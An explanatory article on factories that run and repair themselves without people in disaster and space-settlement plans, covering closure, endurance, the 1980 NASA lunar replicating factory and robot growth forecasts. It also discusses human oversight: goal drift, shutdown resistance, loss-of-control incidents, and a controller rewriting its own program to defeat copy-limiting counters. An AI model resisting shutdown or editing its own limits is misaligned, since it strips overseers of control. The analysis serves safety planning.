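# Human oversight of self-sufficient automated industry in resilience plans

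## Why resilience plans call for industry that runs without people

A resilience plan sets out how to keep people alive and supplied through a disaster or a long loss of outside help. Some plans depend on a self-sufficient industrial system, meaning linked mines, factories, power plants and robots that can maintain themselves for a stated time without human labour or outside supplies. Nobody has built such a system, but designs go back decades, mostly for the Moon, and parts of the idea exist in robot-filled factories and in remotely operated mines and spacecraft. The controller is the software that directs the system, whether a fixed program or an AI model. Human oversight is people's ability to know what the controller is doing, correct it and stop it.

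Suppose a region has closed its borders against a lethal pandemic and depends on one power station and the waterworks it drives. The station's operators share a control room, so when one falls ill, the whole shift goes into quarantine, and the next shift follows a week later. The engineers who could replace them are sick, dead or on the wrong side of the border. Several hundred thousand people still need water. They will get it if the station can run, repair itself and secure its own fuel, but for some weeks or months nobody competent will be watching the machinery that keeps them alive.

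The case is invented, but its first half rests on evidence. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) found in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* that one infection in a control room can put the entire shift in quarantine, and that without planning an energy company could run out of operators within a few weeks. Nuclear plants need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, which requires hundreds of specialists to work close together. During COVID-19, which was far milder than the pandemic they consider, a third of US water utilities ran short of staff. The second half of the case, in which the station keeps running without people, has no precedent.

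### Automated, autonomous and self-sufficient

A plant is automated when machines do the physical work. In most factories full of robots, people still load material, clear jams, change tools and repair what breaks. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026) puts the workforce of a modern car plant with 1,000 robots at 3,000 to 5,000 people. Dark factories normally run without workers on the production floor, but they can still have technicians on call and lorries coming to the site.

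In an autonomous plant, the controller also decides how to handle unexpected problems, such as a cracked casting or a dead pump, without asking anyone. Fang and colleagues calculate how reliable machines must be before staff can leave. If each of a line's *n* stations completes its step without human help with probability ρ, the line completes a full cycle with probability ρⁿ. With 50 stations that are each 99% reliable, the line completes only 60.5% of cycles without stopping, so people have to stay beside it. At 99.9%, it completes 95.1%, or stops about once in twenty cycles. At 99.99%, it completes 99.5%, and they argue that staff can then handle the exceptions remotely.

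Station reliability of 99.99% is far too low for a plant that has also lost its remote staff. At an assumed one cycle a minute, a line that stops once in 200 cycles will stop roughly every three hours and twenty minutes. To have even odds of running for thirty days without a stoppage, each station could fail only about once in three million operations. It is more plausible to use a controller that can clear and repair faults itself, but this requires giving the controller discretion, which creates much of the oversight problem.

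Self-sufficiency is about how much a system depends on outside supplies. *Closure* is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a system can produce, and *endurance* is how long it keeps working after supplies and human help stop. *Autonomous Robot Swarms for Off-World Construction and Resource Mining* (2019) contrasts a self-sustaining base, such as an Old West mining town, with a self-sufficient one, which produces every good and service it needs itself. It also discusses Biosphere 2, a sealed 3.14-acre complex in Arizona that was meant to support eight residents for two years. The complex never became as self-sufficient as its builders wanted, even with people inside to fix things.

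Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a study of the engineering and biology of space settlement, calculates endurance one stock at a time:

Θ = (S − S_min) / D

S is the usable stock of a material, S_min is the level below which operations fail, and D is the net deficit, which is losses and commitments minus what the site produces. The system lasts only until the first indispensable item runs out. If a plant has enough lubricant for 300 days and enough catalyst for 120, its endurance is 120 days, however much steel it can make. Turyshev adds that structural material cannot substitute for a missing sensor or catalyst. A plant can have high closure by weight and still fail early.

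A system can have some of these properties without the others. A space probe may be highly autonomous but unable to make a spare part. A bunker with a good workshop and a trained crew might be self-sufficient for years with hardly any automation. The region in the pandemic case needs a plant with all three properties, a combination that appears much less often in the planning literature than talk of "self-sufficiency" suggests.

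### What the plans ask for

Few resilience plans explicitly call for unattended manufacturing. Most give the work to people, or assume that industry keeps going and leave open who runs it.

Pandemic planning is a good example because an extreme pandemic removes labour. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that 27 million vital workers in the United States would need about 33 million high-grade respirators in the first three months, while authorities could quickly obtain some 7.1 million. Their five priority measures are to mobilise respirators sitting unused in private firms, adapt workplaces and shifts, house workers safely on site, address the workforce's social and economic vulnerabilities, and prepare for infrastructure collapse. The first four are meant to keep people at work. During COVID-19, some crews at water treatment works and on the electricity grid lived on site for a month at a time.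 The fifth measure falls back on simpler technology, such as wood gas, animal power and shortwave radio. Unattended production is not among the five, though the respirator shortage is a strong argument for it. Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial control systems, did use the coronavirus crisis to promote plants with "no workers on site", but its marketing is evidence only that the idea is in circulation.

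Feeding people after the loss of all crops would depend heavily on industry. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) concludes that some countries may be at or near the point where they could survive almost any agricultural disaster by making food from microbes or by chemical synthesis, provided that "modern industry remains intact". Even if the factories survived, a nuclear or biological war, both of which Richards considers, could kill the people needed to run them as well as destroy the crops.

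Refuges are shelters in which a small group survives a catastrophe and then rebuilds. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, make isolation and self-sufficiency the main requirements and treat "surface-independence", the ability to do without the Earth's surface, as the gold standard. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, proposes underground refuges that are "isolated, self-sufficient, and continuously manned". He wants residents inside beforehand because people who enter only after the alarm may bring in a dormant infection. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, also describes constantly staffed shelters but doubts their value, partly because existing shelters already serve some of the same purpose. In this literature, self-sufficiency means that a crew needs nothing from outside,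 which is a different proposal from machines that need no crew.

The argument changes when the refuge is on another world. Roytburg's *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026) quotes the company's filing for its 2026 stock market listing, which warns that life on one planet exposes humanity to "existential threats that are unpredictable and uncontrollable". Part of Musk's pay depends on a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. In Roytburg's own analysis, robots would have to build the habitats, grow the food and make the fuel, and they would need AI that runs on Mars because signals from Earth arrive late. For the Moon, Musk has spoken of "a self-growing city". Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* contrasts that phrase with the company's more guarded language to investors. Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX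 plans to build satellite factories on the moon* reports that Musk also presented plans for these factories in August 2026. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) first disclosed the filing's warning that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never become commercially viable.

A settlement that depends on deliveries from Earth provides very little insurance against a disaster there. Turyshev shows this by assuming a 1% chance, spread evenly over a century, of losing the Earth's population, and a 90% chance that an independent colony would survive that loss. A colony that is independent today would lower the risk of total loss by 0.90 percentage points, while one that needs 30 years to become independent would lower it by 0.63, because it gives no protection against earlier disasters. These inputs are illustrative,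 and Turyshev doesn't estimate the real danger. But a colony that must import controllers, medicines or fuel may have far less than a 90% chance of surviving the loss of Earth, and he finds that nobody can yet say when a colony would become fully independent. Promoters of colonies tend not to compare them with protected food and energy supplies on Earth, but Turyshev argues that if those supplies would lower the risk as much for less money, a colony has no advantage as insurance.

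That kind of independence requires local industry, and a small population pushes that industry towards automation. A lunar colony of 80 people, which Jebari takes as the minimum for repopulating the Earth, would cost an estimated $700 billion plus $150 billion a year, not including the industrial base needed to make it self-sufficient. Eighty people cannot do all the jobs in an industrial economy. On Mars, machinery must also keep working between deliveries, which would be 52 months apart if a single launch opportunity were missed, because ships can leave Earth only about every 26 months. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022), which proposes a data archive on the Moon, likewise makes recovery depend on how self-sufficient the early settlements are, including in manufacturing. These plans imply factories that run without people, but they don't specify them and mostly take the idea no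 further.

Explicit calls for industry that runs without people come from designers working on places where workers cannot live. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes that the first robots make their tools and equipment "without industrial infrastructure or operator direction", at roughly the technical level of the 1800s. The project needs the equivalent of millions of robots, which is too many to ship, so the robots would copy themselves. Human crews would follow with better technology. The paper is a construction plan and does not involve a disaster.

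The most influential design of this type is older. It came from a summer study that NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education sponsored at the University of Santa Clara in California from 23 June to 29 August 1980. Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath edited the proceedings, NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). One group, the Replicating Systems Concepts Team, proposed a lunar factory that could copy itself. It would begin as a 100-ton *seed factory*, the first set of machines delivered to a site, from which the rest grows. Using only local resources and established processing methods, the seed would grow into a full plant that made both goods and more factories. Each round in which existing factories build new ones is a *generation*. The team wanted people on Earth to be able to reprogram the factory remotely, with "a minimum of human tending" on site, because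 labour on the Moon is expensive and dangerous. They also asked how people could limit the copying, whether machines that can rewire themselves would keep the goals they were given, and whether people could still shut the machines down.

The team was motivated mainly by more expensive energy and dwindling ores. Late in the chapter, they also suggest that automated space habitats could serve as insurance by sheltering people from a catastrophe on Earth. They argue that, to be practical, such habitats would have to produce nearly as wide a range of goods as replicating factories. The 1980 study contains the ideas of both a refuge and a factory that runs itself, but links them only loosely.

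*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) fully combines resilience planning with industry that runs without people, but only for a world where no people are left. It describes a "von Neumann's Ark", a robotic system that would operate entirely autonomously, with its own energy supply, and would repair and copy itself so that intelligence outlasts humanity. The paper also presents AI itself as a possible cause of our extinction. The proposal is a speculative sketch, and because it assumes nobody remains for the system to supply or answer to, the problem of human oversight does not arise.

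### Oversight when nobody can come

The central difficulty for every plan that still involves people is that they need the plant most when they are least able to supervise it. An epidemic that empties a power station's control room also creates the need for a station that runs without staff. A war on Earth could cut a Martian settlement off from spare parts and, at the same time, from the engineers who read its fault reports. Turyshev lists pathogens, software and command systems among the things a settlement and Earth might share, and through which one event could harm both.

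His condition for surviving a breakdown is that the total time to detect a fault, isolate it and restore service must be shorter than the time until the first affected stock runs out. In existing plants, staff do much of the detecting and nearly all the awkward repairs. Without them, either the controller does that work or recovery takes longer than the stock lasts. The NASA team wrote that, because designers cannot foresee every disturbance, the machines would need goals and some capacity for solving problems, so that they could restore themselves to working order "with little or no human assistance". But when a controller chooses its own methods unobserved for months, its mistakes have a long time to compound.

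*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a definition of the worst outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It separates adversarial cases, in which a system works against human control, from accidental ones, in which people depend on a system too much to switch it off or it works too fast for them to follow. For an incident in progress, the paper proposes cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, production and power that the AI runs on. The features that make a self-sufficient industrial system useful in a disaster would also make it hard to contain, because it would have most of these resources on one site, under one controller, and would be built to survive being cut off.

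Oversight of such a plant divides into goal stability, shutdown and continuing supervision, and success at one does not guarantee the others.

A system has *goal stability* if it keeps pursuing its original purpose as it learns and is repaired, copied and updated. A waterworks that has replaced half its parts and retrained its controller during a year without staff should still have the goal of delivering safe water to the same people. An off switch does not help if nobody notices that the purpose has changed.

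Safe shutdown depends on both the controller and the plant. *Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Its opposite is *shutdown resistance*, behaviour that prevents or delays the system being switched off. Even if the controller accepts every shutdown command, the plant may be too dangerous to stop. Engineers therefore look for a *safe state*, a condition in which they can leave the plant without causing harm, and this is not always "off". A press might have a *fail-safe* design, which stops safely after a fault, but people would want their drinking-water pumps to have a *fail-operational* design, which keeps working.

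Continuing supervision covers everything between trusting the plant and halting it, including reading its reports, checking them against an independent source, and changing its orders. It requires a working link to the plant and a person with the knowledge and authority to act. In case the link fails, designers can build in a *command-loss timer*, which resets with each valid command and starts a preset response if it runs out. In the pandemic case, both possible responses have serious drawbacks. Shutting the station down would cut off the region's water because its engineers fell ill, while letting it run would leave it operating without human supervision for as long as its stocks and repairs last.

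## How much a factory can make and repair for itself

An unattended plant keeps running until it runs out of something essential that it can't make or repair. Closure determines how many of these things there are, and the plant's stores determine how long each one lasts. The best-known designs concentrate on closure, but people in a region cut off by a pandemic would mainly want to know how long their power station could keep running.

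### Closure and endurance

Freitas and Zachary (1981), who described the lunar factory from NASA's 1980 summer study, divide closure into matter, energy and information. A factory has matter closure if it can process and shape materials in every way needed to build itself. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct all the work. The most concrete test of matter closure is whether the factory could make every one of its own parts, down to the screws. It must also make enough of each part quickly enough, since a plant that wears out twelve pump seals a year but can make only ten will eventually run out.

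When a factory adds a machine to make a missing part, it usually needs a way to make that machine's parts too. Freitas and Zachary point out that the parts list stops growing only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. If that average is *r*, and *r* is below 1, a list of *N* parts grows to N + Nr + Nr² + …, which adds up to N/(1 − r). A list of 1,000 parts therefore grows to 2,000 if *r* is 0.5 and to 10,000 if *r* is 0.9.

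Turyshev states a similar requirement for quantities. Suppose a plant uses up 0.3 tons of machinery for every ton it makes. To have 70 tons left for other purposes, it must make 100. For a network of many products, the condition is:

(I − A)x ≥ d

Here *x* lists how much the network makes of each product, *A* records how much of each product it consumes in making the others, *I* is the identity matrix, and *d* is the yearly demand, including replacement equipment. The network can meet any such demand only if the largest eigenvalue of *A* is below 1, which means roughly that it produces more than it uses up in production. Even then, as Turyshev notes, the calculation doesn't show that the necessary processes exist. For example, a planner can write "semiconductors" in the table without knowing how to make them on site.

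An entire industrial economy does pass the test. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) treats US factories as proof that full closure in matter and energy is possible, since together they can produce more factories. It also describes Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, which made nearly every part of its cars. But Ford supplied it from company mines, coalfields and Brazilian rubber plantations, and people ran all of them. The book's example of information closure without people is computer viruses that copy themselves. That is weak evidence for a factory, because a virus spreads through computers that people build, power and repair.

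A small change in the recycling rate can greatly affect how long a plant's reserves last. In one of Turyshev's examples, a settlement passes 4 tons of water a day through its recycling system. If it recovers 98%, it loses 29.2 tons a year, and a 200-ton reserve lasts just under seven years. At 99.9% recovery, the same reserve lasts 137 years.

Being able to repair units can matter as much as storing spares. Turyshev considers a site with 20 identical units, each with an average life of 30 years, that goes five years without supplies. About three units would fail, but the site would need eight spares to be 99% sure of not running out. If it could repair a failed unit in about five weeks, one spare would be enough. This calculation assumes that units fail independently. But a bad software update or a broken charging station can disable two robots at once, leaving neither able to repair the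 other. In a similar calculation for a pair of robots, Turyshev finds that cutting repair time from two days to six hours makes the pair eight times as dependable if failures are independent, but only 1.36 times as dependable with a modest rate of shared failures.

Because closure and endurance can diverge, Turyshev proposes three measures of self-sufficiency:

- **Product coverage** is the share of each essential class of product that the site makes locally.
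- **Deliveries from Earth per resident per year** include feedstock, chemicals, fuel and production machinery as well as finished goods.
- **Verified interruption endurance** is how long the site has shown that it can go without deliveries.

A site can do well on the first measure and badly on the third. One hypothetical pilot plant in the study cuts ten years of deliveries from 1,000 tons to 419, but still depends on imported inputs. A resilience plan on Earth would count deliveries across the closed border instead of deliveries from Earth, and the third measure would matter most. It is also the hardest to obtain. A year without deliveries proves only that a plant can last one year, unless it also replaced its worn equipment and refilled its stores during the test. Turyshev would count expert advice, software checks, calibration standards and unlisted stores as outside support wherever the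 plant can't do without them. By that standard, needing expert advice would be enough to disqualify many plants that look independent.

### The 1980 lunar factory

NASA's lunar factory is a useful case because its designers tried to work out closure in detail. In Freitas and Zachary's account, the 100-ton seed would arrive with construction robots that would put up a temporary solar array, set out radio beacons for navigation and level the ground. Five paving robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. After a year, the seed would be a disc 120 metres across, under a canopy of solar cells supplying about 1.7 megawatts.

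Mining robots would then strip soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry it to a chemical processing sector, which would extract the useful elements. A fabrication sector would cast and machine these into parts. An assembly sector would store the parts and fit them together, and mobile robots would install the finished machines at the rim, so the disc would grow outwards. A central computer would direct everything. The complete description of the seed came to an estimated 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick today.

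Some of the best-known figures were chosen rather than calculated. Freitas and Zachary picked a mass of 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much and because it lay between earlier estimates for other self-copying systems. They chose the copying time of one year in much the same way. They estimated that the factory would need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. They called the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude.

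The chemistry is the strongest part of the case for closure. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), starts from the 84 elements in common industrial use. A factory that extracted all of them from lunar soil would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because some are so rare there. The team therefore looked for the shortest list of materials and chemicals the factory could work with. They began with the materials for the machines, added the chemicals needed to produce them, then the chemicals needed to produce those chemicals, and continued until there was nothing new to add. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or mineral types and 11 further chemicals.

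Freitas and Zachary calculate what this saves in digging. For each element they define an extraction ratio:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the finished product, Iₙ its share of the soil, and Eₙ the fraction that the process recovers. If an element makes up 1% of the machines and 0.1% of the soil, and the plant recovers 93% of it, the factory must process nearly 11 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The element that requires the most soil sets the total. The 18-element factory needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, or 4,500 tons for a 100-ton copy. With all 84 elements, it needs 2,984 kilograms per kilogram of product, or nearly 300,000 tons per copy.

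The case for parts is weaker. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, concedes that a rigorous proof would take tens of thousands of hours and was "beyond the scope" of the study. It instead uses a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs and seals, to argue that plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could make most of what the factory needed. It assumes that the seed contains about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds, averaging 100 grams each. One casting robot would make moulds for 100 parts at a time and would have to complete 10,000 rounds a year, which allows about 52 minutes per round if the robot runs day and night and never breaks down. The list leaves out microelectronics, for which the study set aside another 7 tons of equipment.

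The team argued on paper that its factory could supply 100% of the chemical elements it needed, but recommended that designers consider settling for 90 to 95% and importing the rest to reduce digging. It calculated that the first 90% would require only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, but that the last few per cent would multiply the digging by ten to a thousand or more. The study also gives a closure figure of 90 to 96%, which comes from earlier research on space factories that did not copy themselves. The team did not demonstrate that its factory could make all its own parts.

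### The last few per cent

Suppose such a factory did reach 96% closure by mass. Each 100-ton copy would then need 4 tons of imports. If the number of factories doubled ten times, starting from one, the 1,023 copies would need 4,092 tons from Earth. Importing them whole would take 102,300 tons, so local manufacture reduces the freight by a factor of 25. But if the shipments stopped, the site could make no more working copies once it had used up its stock of imported parts.

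A plant that only has to keep running needs less from outside than one that has to copy itself. If a tenth of its equipment wears out each year, the same 100-ton plant needs 10 tons of replacements a year, of which 0.4 tons must come from elsewhere. A 4-ton store would last ten years if it held the right parts and they kept well. A resilience plan can therefore use stored parts to make up for incomplete closure, but not for long if the plant has to copy itself repeatedly.

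The missing 4% would consist largely of what designers call "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Microchips are the extreme case because the equipment for making them is so heavy. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighing several tons might be 35,000 times as heavy as what it makes. Importing a few ounces of chips is much easier than importing, and later copying, tons of machinery. Making chips also requires very pure materials, and the chemicals for purifying them would be further items to make or import.

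Precision parts are difficult because errors affect how machines work together, and measurement is difficult because the plant needs a reliable reference. A factory that checks its bearings with a worn gauge will approve bad bearings, some of which may go into the machine that makes the next gauge. Inspection must also be very strict. In Turyshev's example, a structure with 4,000 essential joints has only a 67% chance of being sound if inspection misses a critical defect in one joint out of 10,000. Calibration standards weigh almost nothing, so they barely affect a closure figure based on mass.

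Designers have tried two ways around the problem. In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) propose importing the difficult parts at first and learning to make them later. Their model starts with 7.7 tons of equipment on the Moon. This equipment builds a cruder second generation, 2.5 times as heavy because the local metals are poor, and later generations become more refined. People on Earth initially operate the robots, then gradually hand over to automatic control. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. To reach that point, the third generation must make 80 tons of construction equipment, mainly to build dust-free laboratories for chip production.

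In the model, a total of 12 tons is landed on the Moon if the factories work at half speed, and 41 tons if they work at full speed. The industry ends up with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots at half speed, and as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots at full speed. If the lunar factories never make their own chips, imports keep growing along with the industry. Metzger and colleagues describe their assessment as very rough, and they leave out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the robots from Earth.

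The results depend heavily on the speed of the 3D printers. The model assumes each machine prints 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial printers of the time printed 0.10 to 0.15. Turyshev recalculated the yearly output of the first set of equipment and found that it falls from 24.5 tons to 4.9 if the printers run at 0.1 kilograms an hour. If the site also has sunlight for only 40% of the time, instead of 70%, and a fifth of the parts fail inspection, output falls to 2.24 tons. At 24.5 tons a year, the equipment could make a second set of roughly 19 tons in about nine months. At 2.24 tons a year, it would need more than eight years, and the first set would be wearing out during that time. Turyshev did not rerun the later generations, so this doesn't refute the whole forecast, but it does show that a plausible schedule can slip by years when a few assumptions change.

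Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), designs out the parts that are difficult to make and uses as few materials, kinds of part and manufacturing processes as possible. He proposes vacuum tubes instead of chips because a modern chip foundry costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes. The tubes are bulky but can last a long time; one in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours between 1935 and 1961. Motors are central to the design because, with suitable attachments, they can drive printers, lathes, pumps and vehicles.

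By 2016, Ellery's group had built only pieces of this system. Their first motor, made from 3D-printed plastic, had too much friction because the printed layers were coarse. A metal version worked but turned only about once a second. They had printed steel layers for the core of a conventional motor, but not a complete one, and had not yet printed the circuits. A controller with two artificial neurons steered a small robot around obstacles. The RepRap 3D printer, the existing machine that came closest to copying itself, could make its own plastic parts but not its motors, metal rods or electronics. Ellery nevertheless concluded that self-replicating machines were "within reach".

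Later work in this line of research covers the whole process from raw material to finished part. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts with a list of materials available on the Moon and continues through extraction and purification to 3D printing. *Lunar Demandite*, an inventory of such materials and their uses, argues for ending dependence on Earth as early as possible, partly to avoid political conflict with future settlers.

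The choice between these approaches also affects who or what can run the plant. Ellery acknowledges that giving up the foundry means giving up present-day computers and software. A controller that the factory could make entirely by itself would be simple, perhaps too simple to handle unexpected faults. A factory run by an AI model would need modern chips and have to store them, import them or learn to make them. Whoever supplied those chips would have some control over the plant.

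### What runs without people now

Factories have operated with very few workers for decades. In the 1970s, the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand used a computer-controlled system of six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. According to Freitas and Zachary, three operators and a supervisor ran it on each 12-hour shift, doing work that would otherwise have taken about 30 people. They also reported that FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, planned a plant where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention", though with 100 supervisory staff. By the early 2000s, FANUC could run production for up to 30 days with no one on the production floor, although people still supplied materials, collected products and maintained the machines between runs.

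In 2026, the best-known dark factories are in China. Xiaomi's smartphone plant in Beijing's Changping district, which opened in 2024, runs around the clock, and the company says it has fully automated the key processes. But the plant assembles phones from processors, screens and batteries made in other factories, and engineers look after the production lines. Its closure is close to zero by the standards of the lunar designs. If deliveries stopped, the plant would run until the first component ran out, which could take only days because the business keeps stocks low.

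A chemical plant gives better evidence about control. In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI system operate a distillation unit for 35 consecutive days. Operators had previously adjusted the unit's valves by hand because conventional automatic controllers could not handle it. After a trial of about a year, through summer and winter, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in 2023. This is evidence of information closure, but for only one part of a plant. Staff still ran the rest of the site, feedstock kept arriving and maintenance crews remained available, and nobody tested how long the unit could have run without them.

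Repair by robots is further behind. Turyshev's examples include Dextre, a robot on the International Space Station that operators on the ground control to replace batteries and electrical units of about 100 kilograms. In a NASA experiment on Earth, three robots assembled a metre-scale structure from identical blocks in about 100 hours of work spread over several weeks. Both jobs use parts that engineers designed for robots to handle, so repairing older equipment, such as a waterworks with rusted bolts, would be harder. Turyshev finds no demonstration of robots dismantling and remanufacturing worn machines unattended, or of a fleet that maintains itself.

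In these plants, machines can run production without people in the room, sometimes for weeks. No operator has shown that such a plant could keep running if it lost its remote engineers, repair crews and suppliers.

### How soon industry could do without people

Forecasts of when machines could operate without people differ by decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when "self-sufficient AI" might arrive. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, uses the term for AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance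 that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about what holds robots back. Lee argues that current robot hands lack the touch sensors and fine control of human ones, so picking up an object without crushing it remains difficult. Cotra thinks the main limit is probably the robots' intelligence, as it was with self-driving cars. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and production could grow quickly if better software made them useful. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, much as self-driving cars add lidar and radar to their cameras. Running better software on existing robot hands would test fairly directly who is right.

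Lee's second objection is repair. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out is not economical, however clever it is. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects maintenance and thin profits are among the reasons. Cotra asks whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend once robots with adequate bodies exist and production is doubling every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably, but not that reliability improves predictably. Waymo, the self-driving car company, took much longer than people expected to get from handling 99% of situations to handling nearly all of them.

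The third dispute concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems to do much of this work by then, because automating it is profitable. Where they haven't, a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her answer depends on the AI having time and materials to waste on mistakes, which an isolated plant might not have.

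Besides humanoid robots, Cotra's forecast considers the possibility that very advanced AI might develop small self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Neither has measurements that would settle the matter, since no existing system comes close to what they are predicting.

Their milestone also demands much more than most resilience plans do. It requires industry to grow and to include every chip plant and mine the AI depends on, whereas a power station in a resilience plan might only need to run for a year on stored parts. Lee's objection about repair is weaker at this smaller scale. He concedes that if a thousand robot bodies were enough, an AI could tolerate weekly breakdowns and keep repairing or replacing the robots. His points about hands and tacit knowledge still apply. An ageing power station may depend on habits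 and workarounds known only to its operators, and there is far less money in teaching those to a machine than in automating a chip plant.

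## Limits on copying and growth

Designers let factories copy themselves because a factory small enough to deliver would take too long to do a large job. Freitas and Merkle describe a calculation from a NASA workshop in June 1979, whose participants wanted a million tons of solar cells made on the Moon. A plant that started with 100 tons of equipment and made only solar cells would need 6,000 years, while one that also made more plants would need less than 20. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, pressed the 1980 summer study to take up the idea, but he left with the change of government in 1981 and the agency never funded it.

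A second reason, given in the NASA study, is that every factory eventually runs out of local ore, wears out or becomes obsolete, and one that could build its own successor would not need a human crew to replace it. Replacement requires only one new factory for each old one, whereas the solar-cell plan requires repeated doubling.

If every factory builds one more each year, there will soon be more factories than people can supervise. A single factory becomes 1,024 in ten years and 1,048,576 in twenty. Suppose one engineer can supervise ten factories. A staff of 1,000 could supervise them all for the first 13 years, and doubling the staff would add only one more year. Half the factories would always be less than a year old, so slow faults would not have had time to appear in most of them. A break in contact also does more damage the later it comes. In three years without contact, 8 factories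 would become 64, while 8,192 would become 65,536.

### How fast robot industry could grow

Several recent estimates put the doubling time of fully automated industry at between a few months and a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assume that AI and dexterous robots can replace almost all skilled human labour. In what they call a toy example, automated factories could double in number every two years if they used all their capacity to build more factories, but they use only three quarters of it. Their number therefore grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

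An estimate based on prices gives faster growth. A $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock might do $250,000 worth of labour a year and cost $25,000 to run, so it would pay for itself in under six months. Robots could multiply at that rate only if manufacturers could build them that quickly, and only until the market filled up and the price of robot labour fell.

Other estimates cluster around a year. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, reckon that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology, if AI did all the cognitive work. They note, for comparison, that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US industry data to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. All these estimates start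 from the point when robots can already do the work, and Cotra and Lee's predictions of when that will happen are decades apart.

Robot production is growing fast, but people, not robots, are responsible for that growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. It predicts that robots will speed up the building of other robots only after companies have deployed large numbers of them.

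Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model human-run manufacturing separately from robots that build robots. In their model, robot-made growth sustains itself only if the following number is greater than 1:

P = (r / δ) × e^(Ka)

Here *r* is the number of new robots each working robot contributes per year, δ is the share of robots that retire each year, and *a* is the number of robots in billions. *K* is positive if robots become more productive as their numbers grow, and negative if they get in each other's way. If *K* is zero and robots last ten years on average, each one must contribute more than 0.1 new robots a year, or the population will shrink once people stop adding to it.

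In Zaccone and colleagues' main scenario, people do all the manufacturing. The number of humanoid robots rises from 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050 and about 4 billion in 2100, compared with a United Nations projection of 10.2 billion people in 2100. For robots to match the human population by 2050, their number would have to grow by 73.5% a year for 25 years. The 2050 figure of a billion robots is a market projection that the model takes as given, and nobody has measured *r* or *K* because robots don't yet build robots in this sense. They also point out that a single production rate doesn't show mining, chips, energy and logistics separately, though each would need its own closed chain of production.

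### Counting generations

The simplest limit in the NASA study is a counter. Planners work out how many generations it will take to build the factories they need, and write that number into the instructions that each factory passes on. Every time a factory builds a copy, it crosses off one generation, and when none are left, copying ends. The counter needs no link to people and no information about other factories, so it still works when contact is lost. It fails if it sticks, if an error in copying the instructions changes the number, or if a controller rewrites its own program.

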